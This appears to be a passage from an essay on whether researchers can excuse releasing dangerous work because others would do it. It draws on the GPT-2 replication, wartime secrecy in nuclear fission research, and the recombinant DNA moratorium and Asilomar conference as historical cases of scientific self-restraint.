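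The effect is larger if the harm grows after release. Suppose the tool spreads until it enables 10,000 burglaries a year. If it is released 30 days earlier, it also reaches that rate 30 days earlier, which adds about 820 burglaries. A researcher who speeds up a growing technology by a month should therefore count a month of harm at the later rate, unless better defences arrive first.

The chance that somebody else acts depends on how many others can. If N groups are each able to release a dangerous model, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance that at least one does is:

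1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance that each group releases | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A group that intends to release the model might consider stopping. If nine others could release it, each with a 5% chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that none will, so stopping would probably prevent the release. With 99 others, that chance falls to 0.6%. "Someone else would do it" is therefore a poor excuse when few other groups could release the model and a much better one when many could, even if the groups are equally reluctant in both cases.

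Real groups don't decide independently, so refusing may do more good than the formula implies. One group's release can persuade others that the danger is acceptable, and its refusal can make them hesitate. But the table also shows that a shared norm would have to be very strong. To keep the chance of any release among 100 groups to 10%, each group would have to be about 99.9% likely to refuse.

In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem they called the unilateralist's curse. If each group decides for itself whether releasing a model would be good, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. A model can therefore be released even when most groups correctly judge that it shouldn't be.

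### Whether someone else really would have

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made at about the same time. In machine learning, two teams independently published the variational autoencoder, a method for generating data such as images, in December 2013 and January 2014.

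Hinton's work partly supports his excuse. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a famous paper on backpropagation, which trains neural networks by working backwards from their errors. Paul Werbos had described how to use the idea in the 1970s, and David Parker and Yann LeCun had each published versions in 1985, so somebody else would very likely have brought it to the field's attention. It is less certain that somebody else would have defended neural networks as persistently as Hinton did through the decades when most AI researchers ignored them.

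Lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out discoveries that nobody else was close to making, so they exaggerate how replaceable scientists are. But researchers also tend to abandon a problem once a rival has solved it, so the lists miss some people who would have solved it soon afterwards. We therefore can't tell from these lists how often someone else would have made the same discovery.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is a more direct test. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages. On 22 August, 189 days after the announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a full-size replica they had trained themselves. They estimated that the training had taken about $50,000 of computing.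 OpenAI released the full-size original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI was therefore replaceable by students within about six months. If GPT-2 had been doing steady harm, a delay of 189 days would still have prevented about half a year's worth. The students also had a great advantage, because OpenAI had described its method and shown that it worked. Their success is good evidence that withholding a model's weights delays others for only a limited time once its design is public, but much weaker evidence that another group would have built GPT-2 in 2019 if OpenAI had never started.

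Connor Leahy, another student, then in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a copy and would release it, but he decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He argued that if outsiders always undercut laboratories, it would be harder for them to hold back a truly dangerous model later. His copy was weaker than the original, so he gave up less than he thought. He still showed that a person able to be the "someone else" can decline, although one refusal achieves little when others are able to go ahead, as the Brown students did.

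Whether individual researchers are replaceable also depends on whether progress comes from many small steps or a few large ones. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) measured how much efficiency important innovations had each added by removing them from small models. Together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and further innovations, estimated from other papers, added less than another tenfold.

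Much of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with computing power, so it hardly shows in tests on small models. After allowing for scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from that change. They had to extrapolate far beyond their own experiments, and their total is still about a third of the earlier estimate.

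If they are right, the most capable models would have been much the same without most of the researchers who improved AI's efficiency in those years. That supports the factual half of the excuse for nearly everyone except the eight people who designed the transformer. Even they may have been replaceable, because someone else might soon have made the same advance, however large it was. Other researchers had been using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, since 2014, and a month before the transformer was published, a team at Facebook published a rival design that could also process words in parallel.

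The transformer's gains also depended on enormous training runs that only a handful of companies could afford. One frontier laboratory's refusal is therefore more likely to delay the result, and its executives have less right to "the normal excuse" than most of the researchers whose papers they use.

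## Historical case: nuclear physics, 1939 to 1946

In early 1939 only a few laboratories could do the experiments that would show whether an atomic bomb was possible. "Someone else would do it" should therefore have been a weaker excuse for nuclear physicists than it is for most machine-learning researchers. Yet the physicists failed to agree on secrecy that spring. Secrecy took hold only after war broke out in Europe in September, and it didn't take hold in the United States until 1940.

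### The discovery of fission

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Splitting one nucleus, a process called fission, releases nearly a hundred million times as much energy as burning a molecule of paper (Nagamiya, 2026, *The Atomic Bomb*).

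A bomb would be possible only if each fission released neutrons that split more nuclei. If each fission causes k others, there are kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. When k is 2, about 80 generations are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, and they take about a millionth of a second in total. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Physicists therefore badly wanted to know how many neutrons a fission releases. The average is about 2.5, but k is lower because some neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials.

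### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent on it. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign from letters, telegrams and interviews.

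After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again at Columbia University, where he had neither a job nor much influence. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission and didn't mention secrecy.

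In March, Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, but Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded Fermi to ask *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority.

On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. About a week later Joliot cabled that he would publish.

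Joliot's team published partly because he believed in open international science and the team thought a bomb was many years away. They also expected others to publish if they didn't, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The plan to withhold results seemed to come from two refugees with no authority, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the French result.

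Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official 1945 account, gives a different reason. Smyth thought Joliot refused because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's version is probably more reliable because he had the French team's recollections and the text of the cables. On either account, Joliot had grounds to doubt that the Americans were keeping to the plan.

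The sources also conflict about Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist then visiting America. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) cites Teller's memory that Bohr insisted on openness. Weart found a letter that Bohr drafted at the time, asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing. Bohr may well have opposed secrecy but gone along with it.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

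Weart's conclusion that Szilard came "within an inch of success" seems generous. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. Even if Joliot had agreed, German physicists would have known what to measure. Secrecy might have delayed them, but it would have required every able laboratory outside Germany to keep quiet.

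### Why secrecy worked better in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans mostly continued. When Szilard asked the government for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. The Physical Review confirmed in a 1940 letter that it would hold the paper until he released it. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission, later named plutonium. But in June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that process because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

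Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and used his position to set up a system similar to Szilard's. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to a subcommittee that he chaired, its members commented by post, and Breit told the editors whether to print. Delayed papers kept their original submission dates. For example, the discoverers of plutonium submitted two papers in early 1941 that the *Physical Review* published only in 1946, according to APS News (2024). Two of the discoverers, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, still won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951.

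The war probably contributed more to Breit's success than protecting credit did, since Szilard had offered the same protection in 1939 without success. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Breit also had the academy's authority, and he needed only American editors to cooperate. One of them, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly all important American physics papers. A foreign laboratory could still make the same discoveries, but it couldn't wreck the scheme by refusing to join.

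Smyth praised the scientists for their "complete cooperation" with a purely voluntary system. The system didn't have to last long, though, because most American physicists soon joined war work and almost stopped sending papers to Breit. We can't tell how long they would have accepted it in peacetime. Cryptographers faced that question decades later, when they tried prior review of their own papers.

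### The graphite measurement

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is far easier to obtain than heavy water, the main alternative. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard wanted the result kept secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi not to publish, and he complied.

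In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had. German physicists turned to heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted, as *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts. Weart argued that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), after translating the German reports. Fermi's value for carbon's neutron absorption was 3.0 millibarns (a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron), and Bothe's was 7.5. The modern value is about 3.2. Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months.

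In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged the boron but concluded that making purer graphite was practically impossible. Coke, the raw material, was too scarce even for steelmaking. American physicists had better luck, because a company in Pennsylvania had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Park and colleagues also think that Fermi got so close to the right value largely by mistake.

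They have the better evidence, since the older story comes partly from Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German programme who blamed Bothe after the war. German physicists would have learned from Fermi's figure that carbon could work in principle, which Heisenberg had already predicted, but they would still have lacked pure graphite. Publication in spring 1940 would have given them almost two more years to look for some before the army's review, so withholding the figure may have helped a little. It also kept the figure from British researchers, who continued to think carbon unpromising.

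Withholding Turner's paper did not keep the idea of plutonium out of Germany. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans completed a paper on the idea using only published work, mainly a Soviet article, according to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024). No competent physicist read his paper until 1944. Germany failed to use the idea because its own programme neglected it, which American censors could not control.

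### What Soviet physicists inferred from the silence

In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov urged Stalin to take up the uranium problem. He had noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission, and inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). Readers of TIME could have guessed the same, because the magazine reported that American journals were under "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* was appearing half as often.

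In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser describe the Soviet reaction as an unintended consequence of secrecy, because the silence confirmed Soviet physicists' suspicions and led them to press their government harder. It is less clear that their pressure changed what Stalin did. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought only that Flerov's letter may have played some role.

The historian David Holloway gives more weight to spying in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and Stalin ordered a project in September 1942 after further intelligence arrived. The project stayed small until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. Holloway also describes how a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Birmingham, gave two Soviet physicists a method that helped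 them estimate that a bomb needed about 10 kilograms of uranium. From the lack of publications, Soviet physicists could infer only that others might be working on a bomb.

### From self-censorship to a state project

In 1940 Frisch and Peierls showed that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of the element, would be enough for a bomb. Separating it required industrial plants that no university could afford. American agencies supplied $6,000 for uranium research in February 1940. By November 1941 they had approved projects costing about $300,000, and in 1942 the army took over the work under the Manhattan Project.

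In December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor, which contained about 42 tonnes of uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite. Intelligence officers checked researchers' backgrounds, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, limited what each person could learn about the rest of it. Scientists still made many technical decisions, but they no longer decided whether to build the bomb or whom to tell about it.

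An individual could still refuse to continue. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building one. He promised not to tell colleagues his reasons, so his refusal could hardly encourage others to leave. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that those who stayed had cited scientific curiosity, the hope of saving American lives, and fears for their careers.

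In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, argued in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan with the atomic bomb would set off an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. The government's four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

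Szilard then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Seventy scientists signed it in July, but Groves held it back, and Truman probably did not see it before Hiroshima. Scientists in the field also disagreed about how to use the bomb. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that month, 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15% favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective.

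### Scientists as lobbyists

After the war, scientists could speak in public, and they had some success. Many hoped that a bill Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would end wartime secrecy (Esposito, 2008, *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*). Younger researchers formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists to lobby for civilian control, and Szilard and Einstein helped create a committee to campaign against nuclear weapons.

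The scientists won civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, but not openness. The Act made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default and gave the government a monopoly on the materials that fuel a bomb. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the FBI and a congressional committee then targeted the federation and some of its members as suspected Communist sympathisers. Officials also used the secrecy rules to keep information from critics' lawyers. These controls didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in 1949.

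### Which period people mean

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that some people who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" want a large, coordinated effort to build AI, while others want tight control over information. Both groups have the state project of 1942–45 in mind. Someone who asks researchers to stop publishing dangerous results is closer to Szilard in 1939, when a small international community had to agree among themselves. A researcher who warns legislators about AI is doing what physicists did in 1945–46.

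Combining these periods is misleading. The army enforced the secrecy at Los Alamos, so it doesn't show that scientists can restrain themselves. Joliot's refusal also doesn't show that governments can't control a dangerous technology.

### Nuclear physics and machine learning compared

In 1939, Szilard and his friends could reach most of the important fission researchers outside the dictatorships within weeks, even though nobody had a list of them. By 1943 the army knew who worked on the American project. Machine learning has far too many researchers for anyone to contact them as Szilard did, and each company has a list of only its own staff.

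Universities and research institutes paid for most fission research in early 1939, though Szilard financed an experiment with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. In 1943 the government paid for nearly all the work and could have stopped it by withdrawing the money. Companies pay for today's leading AI models, so a government can't stop the work by cutting a budget. An employee who wants restraint may have to persuade an employer who profits from releasing the model.

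Journals were the only real control point in 1939, and a weak one, because a rejected author could publish abroad. In 1943 uranium and the plants for processing it were much stronger control points, though scarcity could still only delay a determined rival. Groves claimed at the end of 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union found large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied. The most capable AI models also need a scarce input, advanced chips, but people can copy a finished model for almost nothing, which they can't do with enriched uranium.

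Anyone who read *Nature* could see that Joliot had broken with Szilard's plan. Breaches were harder to detect in 1943. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union for years before the British caught him. Building a bomb required huge special-purpose plants, but they were remote and guarded. Companies train AI models in data centres that also do ordinary computing, so an outsider who finds the building still doesn't know whether the work inside is forbidden.

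Physicists who showed restraint in 1939 by withholding results risked losing credit and funding, and Szilard suggested paying the younger ones. In 1943, restraint meant leaving a project that many thought necessary to beat Hitler. The Manhattan Project had one military purpose, so cancelling it would have deprived few people of a useful product, whereas holding back a general AI model can deprive people of help with medicine, translation or programming. This contrast is weaker for 1939, because the French team was mainly interested in nuclear power and so had civilian reasons to continue, as AI companies do now.

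In 1939, outsiders could easily continue their research, as German and Soviet physicists did. In 1943, few countries could spare the industrial capacity to build a bomb. Britain came to depend on American factories, and the German army had already handed its uranium project to a civilian ministry because it didn't expect the project to produce a weapon soon. When the Soviet Union made a bomb its priority after the war, the effort eventually involved over 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. Training a frontier model also takes great resources, though far fewer people. But one person can fine-tune a downloaded model in an afternoon, and nuclear physicists never had to persuade anyone in that position to stop.

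## Historical case: recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1980

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with DNA. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists had tried nothing like it since the physicists of 1939. The biologists asked for more than Szilard, who had only wanted colleagues to keep their results quiet, and they were much more successful.

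### The technique and the feared accident

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves separately from the main chromosome. A biologist can cut a plasmid open with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, then use the same enzyme to cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog. The ends match, so the pieces join when mixed, and a second enzyme seals them. The biologist puts this combined, or recombinant, DNA into a bacterium, which passes the frog gene to its descendants. If the gene works there, the bacteria may make the protein it codes for, such as insulin.

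The experiments usually used *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. In the 1970s many biologists still sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth, so one of them could swallow bacteria carrying a gene from a tumour virus. The laboratory strain would probably die, but it might first pass the plasmid to ordinary gut bacteria, which could spread from person to person. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying the gene would cause cancer.

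Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the worry about recombinant DNA to an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In 1971 she told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended this line of work that winter. In June 1972 Mertz made the combined DNA with a new, much easier method, then destroyed it without putting it into bacteria.

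Nine months later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) got recombinant plasmids to multiply in *E. coli*. They used bacterial DNA, so Mertz's refusal still helped to prevent the experiment that had alarmed Pollack, although she would have been right to say that someone else would use the general technique.

### From the 1973 letter to the moratorium

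Boyer described the result at a conference in June 1973. At the request of graduate students there, the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to warn the National Academy of Sciences that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. *Science* printed their letter in September, and the Academy asked Berg to form a committee.

The committee's open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared on 26 July. Its signatories asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

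- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

They also urged caution with other animal DNA, and asked for an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments.

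The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, though many protested. That is hard to prove, because nobody inspected laboratories and the experiments were small enough to do on a bench. The library is also part of NIH, which has a stake in how this history is told. But rumours of a later breach did spread, so a flagrant breach in 1974 would probably have become known too.

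### Why the moratorium held

Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their researchers knew one another. Berg's committee spread word of the letter at two scientific meetings before it appeared. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme used to cut DNA. Most American researchers in the field depended on NIH grants, so ignoring a request that the Academy had endorsed could have been awkward even before NIH made any rules.

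The signatories also asked for little. The full moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted seven months, until the Asilomar conference, so a biologist could work on frog genes in the meantime and lose hardly anything.

The first victims of an accident would probably have been the researchers. After a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, Berg had his staff's blood tested for antibodies to SV40. Everyone tested had been exposed, though nobody was ill. But Francis Black of Yale had told the meeting that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with progress against cancer.

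Companies had hardly invested in the technique, but some were already interested in it. Cohen reported the invention to Stanford's licensing office a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which he and Boyer had signed. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, during the moratorium. The application didn't require any forbidden experiments, but some Stanford scientists worried about how it would look.

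Europeans suspected instead that the Americans were trying to keep the research to themselves. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop". The colleague said they had published the first exciting results and would continue while a moratorium held everyone else back. Berg responded by involving Europeans in planning the conference, and almost a third of its participants came from outside the United States.

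### The Asilomar conference

The participants met in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now opposed the pause, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Most participants wanted to resume work under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records their agreed principle that containment should match the estimated risk.

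| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets | Putting frog DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it | Putting monkey DNA into bacteria |
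| High | Air locks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | The most dangerous work with genes that could make a microbe more harmful |

Participants ranked monkey DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They agreed to defer a few experiments altogether, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

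The most original precaution was to weaken the bacteria themselves. A careless technician does much less harm with a strain that can't survive outside the laboratory. Participants promised to share safer strains freely, so laboratories had little reason not to use them.

These rankings partly reflected who took part in the discussion. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids, complained that virologists had influenced it and that the strictest bans fell on people who worked with bacteria.

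### The NIH guidelines

NIH turned the principle into detailed rules over the next sixteen months, after public meetings where lawyers, ethicists and consumer representatives also gave advice. It announced the guidelines on 23 June 1976, described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, and said it would send them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each permitted experiment needed a physical containment level, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (an isolated laboratory), and a biological containment level. For *E. coli*, the biological levels ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain, to EK3, a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals or people. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including work with genes for powerful toxins and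 any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. NIH was to review the rules at least once a year.

At the middle level, EK2, tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. If an accident released 1,000 bacteria, the chance that any would do so was about 1 in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture hold around 10¹³ bacteria, and about 100,000 of those could preserve the DNA. That helps explain why the guidelines limited experiments with harmful products to ten litres.

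### Who escaped the rules

At first, the guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later adopted them, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) points out that they were not law. An agency could enforce them only on researchers who took federal money.

Even federally funded scientists didn't always comply with the NIH rules. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. He had mistaken approval for certification. The laboratory discovered the error on 4 February but worked with the clones until early March, and later destroyed them. The group then published an insulin experiment that used a certified plasmid. Yi reports a suspicion that they had not done this experiment as described, because they finished it only three weeks after NIH certified the plasmid.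 An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

By then the scientists were racing to clone insulin, which had obvious commercial value. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial gene instead. The guidelines were strict about natural DNA because it might include unknown and harmful fragments, which a gene built piece by piece does not contain. Genentech avoided these restrictions by using a method that was safer by the guidelines' own reasoning, and it produced insulin in bacteria in 1978.

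Companies generally followed the guidelines voluntarily, but public spirit wasn't their only reason to do so. Stanford said it would require companies that licensed its patent to follow them. Enforcing that requirement would have given a university some control over private work outside NIH's authority.

### What the scientists left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar conference by excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. He considered weapons a very serious issue, but said the meeting was not designed to deal with it. A working group had proposed that the final statement call for a treaty against making altered microbes for military use. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* recounts that the organisers left the proposal out, and participants adopted a vaguer sentence about experiments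 that nobody should do with the containment then available.

When the Asilomar conference met, the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. A sentence about weapons in the conference's statement would probably not have stopped it, since the Soviet government went ahead despite joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. But because Asilomar didn't address weapons, it is evidence only about preventing accidents, not about whether scientists could restrain a government that wants to do harm.

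The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but decided not to. He wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research, and he belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group that thought scientists shouldn't settle such questions alone. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, because biologists could compare safety cabinets without first agreeing on the purpose of genetics.

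### Cambridge makes its own rules

Those excluded from Asilomar soon raised their objections in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 Harvard placed a classified advertisement in a local newspaper for a public meeting about a new laboratory, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and critics of the research invited a city councillor to observe the university's debate. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Mayor Alfred Vellucci then took up the issue. Vellucci had long enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

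Vellucci opened hearings on the evening of 23 June, the day NIH announced its guidelines. The city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents, including doctors, clerical workers and a former mayor. The board met twice a week that autumn to question scientists and hear debates. In February 1977 the council unanimously adopted the board's recommendations, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines compulsory in Cambridge, banned P4 work, and created a city biohazards committee.

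The ordinance did restrict research. David Baltimore complained that the city forbade experiments that NIH would have allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delays, took important cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, so in his case the local rule moved the work without preventing it.

Companies sometimes preferred a strict rule to an uncertain one. When Biogen, which Gilbert had co-founded, wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, it discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. Biogen worked with the city to restore and revise the rules, because neighbouring cities had none and might suddenly impose a ban. It still resisted annual permit reviews, which could have closed a building after the company had spent millions on it.

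### Relaxing the rules

NIH began to loosen its guidelines in late 1978. Biologists had discovered that genes of higher organisms usually contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria can't remove. A bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene was therefore unlikely to make a working protein from it. Over the following years NIH exempted some experiments from review and left more decisions to local institutions, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. A high-containment laboratory that European biologists had built in Heidelberg soon became obsolete.

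As planned, NIH set precautions high and lowered them through annual reviews as knowledge improved. The people who wanted looser rules were often the researchers themselves, but they had new evidence. Talbot (1983) still called the risks hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

This good outcome is weak evidence that the containment worked. If the experiments were nearly harmless, almost any precautions would have seemed successful. The case is better evidence that scientists will accept burdensome rules for a while when they don't yet know how dangerous their work is.

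### Who deserves the credit

Admirers of Asilomar see it as a model of self-government. *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory security, credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early. They partly intended this. *Trust in Science*, a study of gene editing, reports that Berg said researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". Avoiding a law is a success for scientists who want freedom to work, but it doesn't by itself make anyone else safer.

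Aidinoff and Kaiser give the scientists less credit and call their self-policing a small part of a much larger public process. They point to Cambridge and to similar debates in cities such as Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, where residents examined the scientists' proposals before accepting any of them.

The critics are right about enforcement, since the scientists had no power to punish anyone and NIH had to supply the grant conditions and Cambridge the law. But the critics can overstate what the cities added. Most of the Cambridge ordinance consisted of rules that scientists had written, and the residents' board decided that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its task. The board widened the group of people who decided more than the range of questions they considered. The scientists deserve most credit for the first two years, when they raised the alarm about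 their own work before any accident had happened or any public body had noticed.

### Whether biology could do it again

*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marked fifty years since the Asilomar conference and the Biological Weapons Convention. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017, and in February 2025 about 300 people gathered there to discuss biotechnology again. This time the organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and artists as well as biologists, and put biological weapons on the programme.

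Participants also discussed mirror life. The molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins are built from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to fund the work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself but gave up the project.

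This call has most of the advantages that the Berg letter had. Few laboratories could attempt the work, the work depends on grants, and no company is close to selling a mirror bacterium. The scientists thought one was at least a decade away, so stopping would mean giving up even less than it did in 1974. The difficulty is deciding where to stop. Mirror-image molecules could be used to make long-lasting drugs, and the signatories wanted that research to continue, but some of the same tools would also help someone build a whole mirror cell.

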